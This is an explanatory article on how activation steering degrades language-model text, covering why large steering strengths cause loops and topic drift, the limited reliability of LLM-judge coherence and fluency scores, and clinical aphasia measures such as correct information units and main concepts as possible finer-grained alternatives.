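# Measuring how steering degrades model text with clinical tests of impaired discourse

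## How steering breaks text and what clinicians measure in impaired speech

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some trait, such as honesty or cheerfulness, and adds that direction to the activations while the model writes. A small addition shifts the tone or behaviour and leaves the prose readable, but a large one makes the text repetitive, off-topic or meaningless.

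Researchers mostly look for this damage with a single number, which Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Steering Shifts Discourse* is usually a coherence score or perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Either score can show that quality dropped, but not what got worse. Clinicians who treat aphasia, an impairment in producing or understanding language that follows brain damage, have worked on a similar problem for decades. Their patients' speech also goes wrong in several ways, and they have built tests that record each one separately. The evidence is mixed on whether such tests would describe steering damage in more detail, and more reliably, than a single score.

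### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Engineers call this vector the residual stream and write it as h. After the last layer, the model turns h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the next token.

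Steering starts with two sets of examples that differ in the trait of interest. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, give an unusually concrete case. For an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, one of them rated all 529 paragraphs of the book on the Beaufort wind scale. The team then ran the 74 calmest and the 117 stormiest passages through a small Llama model, recorded the activations at the last token of each passage, and averaged each group. Subtracting the storm average from the calm average left a vector of 3,072 numbers that points from storm towards calm. If μ₊ is the average for examples that show the trait and μ₋ the average for examples that lack it, the steering vector is

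v = μ₊ − μ₋

and steering replaces the residual stream at a chosen layer with a shifted copy:

h ← h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way, so the same vector could make the installation's prose stormier.

Studies using this formula differ in where they add the vector and how they find its direction. Wei and colleagues added the vector only at the latest token, at every step of writing, whereas Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, added it at every position of the prompt. Instead of using a difference of averages, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, took their direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable features.

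The effect of a given α depends on the length of v and on the model. Adarsh and colleagues used values up to 2 for a Llama model, 3 for a Gemma model and 4 for a Qwen model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two sets of examples. This makes α easier to interpret, but most papers use their own scale.

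### Why a large α damages the text

Coherence can fall steeply as steering gets stronger. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 313 prompts at several steering strengths (α), and each answer was scored for coherence from 0 to 100. At α = 1, all 313 answers scored above 50. At α = 3, 63 did. At α = 5, four did, and the mean score was 4.3.

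Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the general shape of this decline with a simplified model in which the mathematics is tractable. Give each token z a number M(z), the log-odds, which is high if the token is much more likely in contexts that show the trait than in contexts that lack it. In the simplified model, adding αv to the activations multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its log-odds, after which everything is rescaled to sum to one:

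p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

Suppose a model steered towards joy has just written "Stir the sauce until it is". The three candidates for the next word, with invented log-odds, are "thick" at 0, "lovely" at 1 and "joyful" at 2.

| Steering strength α | "thick" | "lovely" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 5 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

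The probability of "lovely" rises at first and then falls, because "joyful" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token rises and falls this way except those with the very highest and very lowest log-odds. They also prove that tokens unrelated to the trait peak at a lower steering strength α than tokens related to it. Over some range of strengths, therefore, the trait shows clearly and the vocabulary is still varied. Beyond that range, a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

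A second result is that, for small α, steering raises cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the model predicts real text, in proportion to the square of α. Doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase, so weak steering always does some harm, but very little.

In the simplified model, each context contains only one concept, and concepts are separate lists of words. Its designers concede that this is unrealistic, but when they steered eleven real language models, they found the same rise and fall in token probabilities and the same U-shaped cross-entropy curve around zero.

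In the real models the curve also flattens out at extreme strengths, because a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, rescales its activations to a standard size before using them. Once αv is far larger than h, the rescaled vector is almost entirely the steering direction, and the output probabilities stop depending on the prompt. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens under steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The same few tokens are then the most likely at every step, whatever the model has already written, which is one way it can get stuck in a loop.

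Text usually degrades well before the prompt stops having any effect, and researchers explain that middle range differently. During training, a model's later layers receive activations only from a limited region of the space, often called a manifold. Pushing an activation in a straight line along v can move it out of that region, and the later layers must then decode an input unlike any they were trained on. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Why Steering Works*, where decoding becomes less reliable with distance from the region. They measured what they call utility, the total probability that a model gives to either of two opposed but sensible answers. Utility peaked near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

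That pattern fits the drift account, but it would also fit others. Xu and colleagues assume the link between distance and bad decoding and support it by fitting curves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also lists the link as a hypothesis. Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They mapped the curved surface that a model's activations occupy on particular tasks, then steered either along that surface or in a straight line. Steering along the surface kept the model's behaviour close to its natural range, while steering in a straight line produced unnatural outputs.

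Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a method in *In-Distribution Steering*. At each token, they chose the largest α that kept the activation within the range of natural examples of the target behaviour, and the text stayed coherent. In all six models they tried, the method also shifted behaviour more, on average, than a fixed strength did on classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the text does not seem to have stayed coherent merely because the steering was weaker.

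The effect of steering depends on how often it is applied as well as how strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues held α fixed and steered a random fraction of tokens, and both perplexity and repetition rose with the fraction. In one Llama model, steering half the tokens was enough to keep over 95% of the reduction in toxic language. In *VERS* (2026), edits at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer had a steady effect up to the fiftieth paragraph, with little sign of accumulating harm.

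Damaged text can also lead to more damaged text, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its context. Wei and colleagues let their model continue from ten of its own earlier passages without correction. The continuations were clean 82% of the time when all ten passages were clean, compared with 28% when all ten were degenerate.

Models also break in different ways under the same steering. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models towards emotions and compared perplexity at a weak and a strong setting. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8 as the text became incoherent. In a small Gemma 3 model, it fell from 60.5 to 19.6 because the output had collapsed into repeated words ("contentment contentment"), which are easy to predict. Judged by perplexity alone, this collapse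 would look like an improvement. Low perplexity does not prove collapse either, since a Gemma 2 model's perplexity fell to 5.0 and Jeong classes its output as coherent.

### How clinicians collect and score discourse

Clinicians and researchers use the word discourse for any stretch of language longer than a single sentence. To assess a patient's discourse, they usually collect a sample by setting a task. AphasiaBank's *Instructions for Discourse Tasks*, the script for a large shared collection of recordings, standardises these tasks. The examiner shows a set of pictures about a broken window and asks for a story with a beginning, a middle and an end. Later the patient looks through a picture book of Cinderella, the examiner puts it away, and the patient retells the story from memory. Then, without showing any pictures, the examiner says, "Tell me how you would make a peanut butter and jelly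 sandwich." If the patient is silent for ten seconds, the examiner gives a second prompt from the script. Afterwards someone transcribes the recording and scores the transcript.

These tasks are easier to score than free conversation because the examiner knows roughly what a healthy speaker would mention. *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders*, a review, notes that in picture description the picture determines which people, objects and actions should appear, so a scorer can count how many the speaker mentioned.

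The scoring methods fall into three groups. Information counts measure how much relevant and accurate content the speaker conveyed. Cohesion analyses examine the links that words make between sentences, such as pronouns, connectives and repeated nouns. Coherence analyses examine how well the meaning of each statement fits with the statements around it and with the overall topic.

The third family, aphasia batteries, consists of standardised sets of tasks scored for the severity and type of impairment. They typically combine a sample of connected speech with separate naming, comprehension and repetition tasks. These isolated tasks can miss the subtler problems of people with mild aphasia, as *Expanding the scope* notes in arguing for more attention to discourse.

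The division loosely matches the one in *Creating a Theoretical Framework to Underpin Discourse Assessment and Intervention in Aphasia* (Dipper, Marshall and colleagues, 2021), which says discourse can fail at the level of the language itself, the information it carries, or the links between pieces of information. A therapist needs to know which levels are impaired, because a patient may do badly on one and tolerably on another.

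### Two damaged passages

Almost the same cooking task exists for language models. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clinical battery to written text, and one of its prompts is "Describe the steps to make a simple meal." Here are two answers to that prompt, invented for illustration.

Passage A:

> Boil the water. Add the pasta to the water. Add the pasta to the water. Add the pasta to the water. Add the pasta to the water.

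Passage B:

> Boil the water. The water remembers the harbour where my brother sold his boats. Boats are patient. They drain the pasta of its weather.

A language model with a short rubric for fluency or coherence would rate both passages low, and fairly, since neither is a usable recipe. But they fail in different ways. Passage A stays on the subject, and each of its sentences would be a sensible instruction on its own, but it gets stuck. In a patient, this would count as perseveration, the repetition of a word, phrase or idea that no longer fits. Passage B is grammatical and never repeats a sentence. It even carries words forward from one sentence to the next ("water", "boats", "they"), but it stops being about the recipe.

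Both types occur in real output. One passage from Wei and colleagues' installation degenerates into the word "sailors" repeated again and again. Another leaves Conrad's ship for two characters called Kael and Lyra under a pair of moons. A language model acting as judge flagged 65% of passages as degenerate under ordinary steering. It also flagged 50% without steering, because a model that continues its own output for hundreds of steps tends to wander anyway. Drift like that in passage B was common under every method they tried, whereas incoherent language, which includes the "sailors" loop, rose most under ordinary steering. A test that detects drift therefore identifies a fault in the text, but attributing that fault to steering requires a comparison with unsteered text from the same set-up.

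### Reliability, validity and the two claims

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. *Evaluation of reliability and validity of the Serbian Aphasia Screening Test* reports three checks of it. A second scorer marked every response without seeing the first scorer's marks, which tested agreement between raters. The first scorer then marked every response again, which tested that scorer's consistency, and 20 patients retook the test six weeks later, which tested stability over time. For steered text, the nearest equivalent of retesting a patient is to generate new answers with the same model, prompt and α and check whether the scores stay similar.

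Raw percentages of agreement can flatter a measure, because two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this when the scores are categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 passages into "loops" and "does not loop". Each marks ten as looping, but only five of the passages are the same, so the raters agree on 90 of the 100. Because both rarely use the "loops" label, they would agree on 82 by chance alone, and kappa is only 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

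*Narrative analysis in individuals with Parkinson's disease following intensive voice treatment* reports raw agreement of 82.2% and a kappa of 0.809 between raters who judged whether key statements were present, accurate and complete in picture descriptions by people with Parkinson's disease. With a kappa that high, very little of the agreement can be due to chance. Kappa becomes erratic when a category is very rare, so Adarsh and colleagues switched to another statistic for the text properties that seldom appeared in their samples.

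The usual statistic for scores on a numerical scale is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from raters or other noise. If real differences contribute a variance of 9 and noise a variance of 1, the ICC is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the passages are all about equally bad, so that real differences contribute only 1, the same noise gives an ICC of 0.5. The ICC therefore depends on the spread of the sample as well as on the raters, and an instrument tested on everything from flawless prose to gibberish will have a higher ICC than the same instrument tested only on mild damage.

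Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A reliable score can still be invalid. A script that computes perplexity returns the same figure for the same text every time, but as Jeong's looping Gemma model shows, that figure can badly mislead anyone who takes it for fluency. Clinical measures can also lack validity. Dipper and colleagues cite reviews that found more than five hundred ways of measuring discourse in aphasia research. In one of those reviews, none of the measures had an explicit basis in any theory of how people produce discourse. For many of them, it is hard to say exactly what a higher or lower score indicates, even in the patients they were designed for.

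The case for using clinical tools on steered text therefore contains two claims that need separate evidence. "Finer-grained" means that the tools assign different profiles to texts that fail differently, such as passages A and B, which a single rating groups together. "More reliable" means that repeated scoring under unchanged conditions agrees better than repeated judge ratings do. A tool could easily be finer-grained without being more reliable. Raters who must decide whether each of twenty faults is present have many more chances to disagree than raters who give one overall mark, and the kappas for the rarer faults will be the least stable. Showing that a clinical measure separates loops from drift supports only the first claim. Testing the second requires repeated scores from both the clinical tool and the judge on the same steered passages.

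## How reliable a single judge rating of steered text is

A judge rating is one overall score that a language model gives a text after reading a short rubric. Two such ratings are common in steering research. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing steering methods, rates fluency on a 0–2 scale. Anthropic's researchers rated coherence on a 0–100 scale in their work on persona vectors, which are steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy.

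Judges using either rubric are good at telling ruined text from intact text. There is much less evidence that they can grade the text in between, and researchers usually choose how strongly to steer within that range.

### The AxBench fluency score

An AxBench judge gives each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the target concept, addressing the user's instruction, and fluency. A fluency score of 0 means the text is not fluent, 1 means it is somewhat fluent but has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 means it is fluent with minor issues at most. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this scheme in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and define fluency as a property of the response alone, whereas the instruction score compares the response with the instruction. The sentences in the earlier passage that drifts from pasta to a harbour are grammatical, so it would lose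 marks mainly on the instruction score.

AxBench combines the three scores with a harmonic mean. If C, I and F are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency, the combined score is

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and O is 0 if any of the three is 0. A response that scores 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. The ordinary average would be 1.67, so the harmonic mean penalises a single weak score more heavily.

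The combined score also doesn't show which of the three scores was low. A fully fluent response that only partly expresses the concept gets the same 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that doesn't express the concept at all gets 0, and so does gibberish. The score can take only five values (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), so it is better suited to comparing averages over many responses than to describing any one of them.

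The average score also depends on whether the three scores are combined before or after averaging. Yang and colleagues combine the scores for each response and then average the results. In *MetaSteer*, the combined scores that Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) report match the formula applied to the three averages. Suppose steering leaves half the responses with perfect scores (2, 2, 2) and reduces the fluency score of the other half to zero (2, 2, 0). Combining first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1, while averaging first gives 2, 2 and 1, which combine to 1.5. Anyone comparing AxBench scores across papers therefore has to check which order each paper used.

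The fluency score may also fall for reasons other than damaged activations. Jafari and colleagues tested a prompting baseline, in which the prompt includes a request for the concept and the activations are left unchanged. Its average fluency across six models was only 1.06 to 1.41 out of 2. These models can normally write clean English, so the scores are probably low because working an unrelated concept into an answer makes the prose awkward. On a different benchmark, PersonalityBench, average fluency was 4.99 or 5.00 for every model under both prompting and the team's own method. The maximum score is evidently 5, so these results cannot show which method does less harm.

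### The persona-vector coherence score

To score coherence, the judge reads a question and an answer and replies with a number from 0 to 100. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives the rubric's wording. A score of 0 is for text that is "not even valid English", 50 is for an answer that "seems a bit confused; the model is rambling", and 100 is for one that shows a clear understanding of the question and "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". The rubric describes no other points on the scale and doesn't mention repetition, so a judge has to decide without guidance how to score the earlier recipe that loops on "Add the pasta to the water".

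The rubric also requires the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on hallucinations. In practice, the ban seems to have little effect on the scores. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini score answers for coherence and, separately, for how strongly they expressed a trait. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model towards hallucinating, its answers averaged 98.7 out of 100 for hallucination at a setting where they averaged at least 75 for coherence.

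Researchers usually score a text by averaging the numbers the judge could write, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If a judge puts a probability of 0.6 on 80, 0.3 on 75 and 0.1 on 50, the text scores 75.5. This removes the randomness of sampling a single number, but the extra precision does not bring the score closer to what a human reader would give. Jin and colleagues discard a score when less than 0.25 of the probability falls on numbers. If judges tend to respond to the worst texts with something other than a number, this rule would make the average across texts look better than it should.

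Averages over many answers are also ambiguous. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a Llama model towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 under prompting. A score of 49.3 would count as "rambling" on the rubric for persona vectors, but a mean near 50 can come from answers that all ramble or from a mixture of good answers and gibberish. Relevance, scored separately, was similarly lower, at 44.0 under steering compared with about 80 under prompting.

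### Damage that benchmarks miss

Despite these oddities, judges detect damage that other standard measures miss. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model and a Llama model towards and away from six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a defeatist one they call "loser". They compared GPT-4.1-mini's coherence scores with perplexity and two benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of instruction-following).

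Coherence collapsed as steering grew stronger, and it fell fastest when steering amplified the persona. MMLU scores fell by at most about 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity did not predict the collapse either. In Qwen, it worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. In Llama, it roughly tracked coherence.

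MMLU stays stable because a model that only has to pick an option has no opportunity to get stuck in a loop. As *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) points out, a multiple-choice exam does not test how a model behaves when it generates text.

The texts are better evidence for trusting the coherence score than the disagreement between measures, which is not proof on its own. Izawa and colleagues print the Qwen model's answers to "How do I properly recycle household items?" under a system prompt that asks for humour, at increasing strengths of steering towards humour.

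| Steering strength α | Coherence score | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 | Mostly usable advice with jokes throughout |
| 1.0 | 45.6 | Tips that wander into garbled film references |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | Broken sentences that end in a run of "like" and "no" |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | Mostly "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | Almost entirely "like", "just" and "you" |

Few readers would dispute the order or the lowest scores, but the middle of the scale is harder to interpret because texts with very different faults score within eight points of each other. The recycling answer, at 45.6, no longer follows a coherent line of thought. A post about saving a local bookshop scored 48.2. It uses many capitals and emoji and includes a promise to save an "OLD BOOK OF HOPE". An answer about what to tell colleagues after a missed deadline scored 52.8. It is gloomy and full of "you know" and "uh", but it does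 tell the reader what to say.

Izawa and colleagues also checked the judge against people. Three annotators, none of them native English speakers, read 60 pairs of steered texts and picked the more coherent one in each pair. On average they agreed with the judge on 55 pairs, or 91.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

However, each pair combined a text that the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30. The check therefore shows that people can see a gap of at least 50 points, but not whether they would rank a text scored 70 above one scored 55. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) has the same limitation in its check of a judge that scored texts for evil. One person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and another on 29, but every pair combined a text scored below 20 with one scored above 70.

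Even with such wide gaps, agreement in Izawa and colleagues' check varied by persona. It was 100% for the sycophantic, humorous and passionate personas, 90% for hallucination, and 80% for evil and "loser". The team noticed that incoherent text from the first three personas often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, which was less common in the other three, so the annotators may have recognised some of the damage by its appearance.

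The untested middle matters because researchers set thresholds there. Jin and colleagues count a steering setting as usable only if mean coherence is at least 75, a cut-off they took from the original persona-vector work. They chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, where their Llama model averaged 75.5 and only one of its three traits stayed above the cut-off. An error of a few points in the judge's ratings could change which settings count as usable. The confidence intervals would not reveal such an error because, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, they do not capture variability in the judge.

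### Scoring the same texts twice

Studies that ask people to score texts, instead of choosing between two, test the judge on the full scale. Yang and colleagues report that five people each scored 30 texts for AxBench. Scores correlated at 0.57 between one person and another, and at 0.58 between the judge and people.

The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable argument for using it in place of human raters. But a correlation of 0.57 means one person's scores account for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.57² is 0.32). If people agree this loosely on what the rubric means, matching their level of agreement is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable. Neither correlation measures agreement on fluency separately from the other AxBench scores.

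Macocco and colleagues report fluency separately, and with far more texts. They sampled 1,200 short continuations written by models under steering, prompting or fine-tuning, and divided them among themselves for scoring. They used the same 0–2 instructions as the judge, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and did not know which method had produced each text. On fluency, the judge and the human gave the same score to 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and by two points on 15. The weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement, was 0.62.

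There were only 15 large disagreements, so the judge very rarely called a text fluent when the human called it broken, or the reverse. Most disagreements involved the middle score. All the human raters also scored another 30 texts, and kappa between them averaged 0.82. That average covers every measure, not just fluency, and the raters were the paper's authors, who probably share more assumptions about the rubric than outsiders would. Even so, it suggests that people who know a rubric well can agree with each other better than the judge agreed with them.

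Some of the disagreement was systematic. On the separate score for following instructions, kappa was only 0.46, largely because the judge scored 176 texts as 2 that the humans scored as 1. Many of these texts merely elaborated on the prompt. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" would define the word "belief". The judge counted this as following the instruction and the humans did not, although both were given the same rubric.

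Random error contributes as well. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, steered two small models away from toxic language and had GPT-4o-mini score the fluency of the output from 0 to 2. Across three runs, the judge's agreement with itself was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. The team had set the judge's temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model choose its most likely answer every time, and its scores still varied. A judge that does not fully agree with itself cannot fully agree with anyone else. Averaging several calls can reduce this kind of error, but it does nothing about a judge that consistently reads the rubric differently from people.

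In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) give an example of consistent misreading. They had two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and compared the scores with the median of three experts' ratings on 320 summaries. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, so the judges disagreed with the experts more than would be expected by chance.

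Haldar and colleagues suspect that their rubric contributed to the judges' disagreement with the experts on fluency, because it listed the absence of formatting problems as part of fluency and every summary in the collection is in lower case. The rubric is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because crowd workers who had rated the same collection also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39. Simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal activations agreed with the experts much better, at around 0.6, so the activations contained information about fluency that the judges' scores did not reflect.

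None of these summaries came from a steered model, so the negative figures should not be assumed to hold for steered text. But the suspected cause could easily affect steered text too. Izawa and colleagues observed that steering towards an excitable persona produces capitals and missing line breaks. A judge that treats formatting as part of fluency would mark such text down even where the sentences are sound.

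### Why the coefficients do not form a ranking

The figures for AxBench (0.58), Macocco and colleagues (0.62), Goyal and colleagues (0.77) and Izawa and colleagues (91.7%) measure different things, so comparing them does not show that some judges are better than others.

A correlation ignores any constant difference between two raters, while alpha counts it as disagreement. Suppose experts give half of a large set of texts a 5 and the other half a 4, and a judge always scores exactly two points lower. The correlation is 1. If disagreement is measured by squared differences, the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. The average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the pooled 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s is 2.5, so alpha is 1 − 4/2.5, or −0.6. A researcher could still use this judge to find which of two steering methods does less damage, but one who used its scores to discard every text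 below 4 would discard them all.

Kappa, like the ICC, depends on the mix of texts as well as on the judge, as Macocco and colleagues' results show. For concept expression, the judge and humans gave identical scores to 992 texts and differed by two points on 55. Both figures are worse than those for fluency, yet kappa is higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.62, because it corrects for chance agreement. If a match gets full credit and a one-point difference gets half, the published figures imply that chance agreement alone would give about 78% of the possible credit for fluency but only 52% for concept expression. Fluency scores probably clustered on one value, much as in the earlier example of two raters who seldom used the "loops" label.

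Goyal and colleagues' 0.77 involves no human ratings, so a judge that gave every looping text a 2 on every run would score perfectly on their test. Izawa and colleagues' 91.7% comes from choosing between two very different texts, which is far easier than placing one text on a scale. The percentage would almost certainly have been lower if they had paired texts with neighbouring scores.

### Newer judges and broader test suites

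GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and OLMo 2 are old models as of late 2026, and current ones may well agree better with people. Jin and colleagues had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, rescore some of their steered answers. All three favoured the same steering method on coherence, so the team's result is less likely to be specific to GPT-4.1-mini. However, the three models agreed on averages over many answers, where errors on individual texts tend to cancel out. They could also make the same errors as each other, which only a comparison with human raters would reveal.

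Better judges would not make the score more detailed. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, an evaluation suite from October 2026, because earlier benchmarks covered the side effects of steering only piecemeal. They used it to compare 23 methods on two Gemma models. Of its 15 metrics, two measure social bias and two measure instruction-following, but only one, the 0–2 fluency score, measures language quality.

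In their results, no activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the steered models often still expressed the concept, but fluency and relevance tended to fall further. A more detailed score would help here, because a lower fluency score in Korean might mean that the model repeated itself, slipped into English or made grammatical errors, and the 0–2 scale doesn't distinguish between these problems.

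## Counting information units and main concepts

The coherence rubric has no rule for scoring a recipe that repeats itself. Clinicians have had a rule for repetition since 1993, when Nicholas and Brookshire published a system for scoring how much information people with aphasia convey when they talk. The system counts correct information units (CIUs). A CIU is a single word that is intelligible, accurate, relevant and informative about the picture or topic the examiner has set. Repeated words add to the length of a sample but don't count as CIUs.

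Trained scorers mostly agree on which words are correct information units (CIUs), and patients' scores are fairly steady from one session to the next if the samples are long enough. But the main score, the percentage of words that are CIUs, is a poor way to tell a loop from drift.

### The rules

The tutorial *Spoken Discourse Analysis Resources for Clinicians* (2025) gives the steps in order. The clinician times the sample and transcribes it word for word, except for remarks about starting or finishing the task.

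The scorer then counts every word that is intelligible in context, even if it is mispronounced or irrelevant. *Data-driven classification of narrative speech characteristics in stroke aphasia* gives the example of "hiscup" for "hiccup", and also counts "you know", "nope" and complaints that the task is hard. Noises such as "uh" do not count.

Last, the scorer decides which of those words are CIUs. They don't have to form grammatical sentences, but they have to be true of the picture or topic and add something new. *Dissociated repetition deficits in aphasia can reflect flexible interactions* lists perseverations and paraphasias (wrong words or sounds produced in place of the intended ones) among the material that counts as words but not as CIUs. Two scores follow:

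percentage of CIUs = 100 × CIUs / words

CIUs per minute = CIUs / minutes of speech

The percentage measures how informative the speech is, and the rate measures how efficiently the speaker conveys the information.

Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Machine Learning for Aphasic Discourse Analysis*, score the example "uh bog uh dog chased a xxx up a tree", where "xxx" marks unintelligible speech. It has seven words, five of which are CIUs ("dog", "chased", "up", the second "a" and "tree"). "Bog" doesn't count because it is the wrong word, and the first "a" doesn't count because the noun it introduced is lost. A scorer therefore has to judge each word in context.

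### Scoring the two recipes

The looping recipe, passage A, has 27 words. "Boil the water" contains three CIUs, and the first "Add the pasta to the water" contains six. The other 18 words are repeats, so the score is 9 out of 27, or 33%.

Passage B, which shifts topic to a harbour, has 24 words. "Boil the water" again supplies three CIUs. A generous scorer would also accept "drain the pasta", for a total of six, or 25%. A stricter scorer would reject that phrase because the passage has boats draining weather, not water, from the pasta, and would count only three CIUs, or 12.5%.

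These two scorers agree on 21 of the 24 words (87.5%), but one gives the passage twice the score of the other, and kappa is only 0.60. When a text contains few CIUs, disagreement over three words can change the score a lot. High agreement on mostly intact speech is therefore weak evidence that scorers would agree on the percentage for badly damaged text.

The generous scores, 33% and 25%, are also close together, although the passages fail in different ways. A real patient can have a similar score. *Test-Retest Stability of Discourse Measures in Individuals with Aphasia* (Fassbender, 2016) includes a transcript of someone describing pictures mostly in fragments, such as "the kitty" and "the dog". Asked how to wash dishes, the speaker produces 21 words and no CIUs. The whole transcript has 46 CIUs in 129 words, or 36%.

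So the percentage alone is hardly more specific than a judge rating. The passages differ in why words failed to qualify. On the generous count, each has 18 words that are not CIUs, but in passage A they are all repeats, and in passage B they are irrelevant or false. The standard score and the usual software both discard this distinction. Under the instructions in TalkBank's *Correct Information Units (CIUs)*, coders put the same code beside every word that should not count, and a program then does the arithmetic. Using separate codes for repeated, irrelevant and inaccurate words would preserve the distinction with little extra work.

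### Main concepts

A text can have a high percentage of CIUs and still leave out most of the important content. For example, a pasta recipe consisting only of "Boil the water" would score 100%. Nicholas and Brookshire's second method, published in 1995, detects such omissions by checking a sample against a list of main concepts, the essential statements that most healthy speakers make when given the same task.

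*Test–Retest Stability of Word Retrieval in Aphasic Discourse* (Boyle, 2014) lists the four possible scores for a concept. A concept is accurate and complete if all its essential information is present and correct. It is accurate but incomplete if the information given is correct but an essential part is missing. It is inaccurate if any essential part is wrong, and absent if none of its essential information appears.

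A plausible list for a pasta recipe has four concepts: boil the water, add the pasta, drain the pasta and serve it. The two passages then score as follows.

| | Passage A (loop) | Passage B (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| CIUs / words | 9 / 27 | 6 / 24, or 3 / 24 |
| Percentage of CIUs | 33% | 25%, or 12.5% |
| Boil the water | Accurate, complete | Accurate, complete |
| Add the pasta | Accurate, complete | Absent |
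| Drain the pasta | Absent | Inaccurate |
| Serve it | Absent | Absent |

The concept scores show that passage A gives the first half of the recipe correctly and never reaches the second. Passage B starts correctly, skips a step and garbles another. The concept scores are more informative than the percentages, but they don't show that passage A loops, because a recipe that stopped after "Add the pasta to the water" would have the same four scores.

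The disputed phrase in passage B is still a problem. The generous scorer might well call "drain the pasta" accurate and complete, which would move one of the four concepts from one end of the scale towards the other.

The method also depends on knowing in advance what a speaker should say. When Boyle asked patients about their usual Sunday, the answers had no main-concept score because everyone's Sunday is different. The Text Aphasia Battery's cooking prompt has a milder form of this problem because it asks for "a simple meal" without naming one. A model that gave perfect instructions for an omelette would score "absent" on all four pasta concepts. Naming the dish in the prompt avoids this, as in AphasiaBank's peanut butter and jelly sandwich task.

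### Agreement between scorers

In *Impaired discourse content in aphasia is associated with frontal white matter damage*, three trained raters scored the same six patients. They agreed on 98% of words and 95% of CIUs, using extra written rules for cases the 1993 system does not cover. In *The lesion correlates of impaired content word fluency during spoken discourse*, one rater scored five patients' samples twice and matched their own first CIU scores 93% of the time. Boyle reports agreement above 88% for CIUs and above 80% for each of the four main-concept categories.

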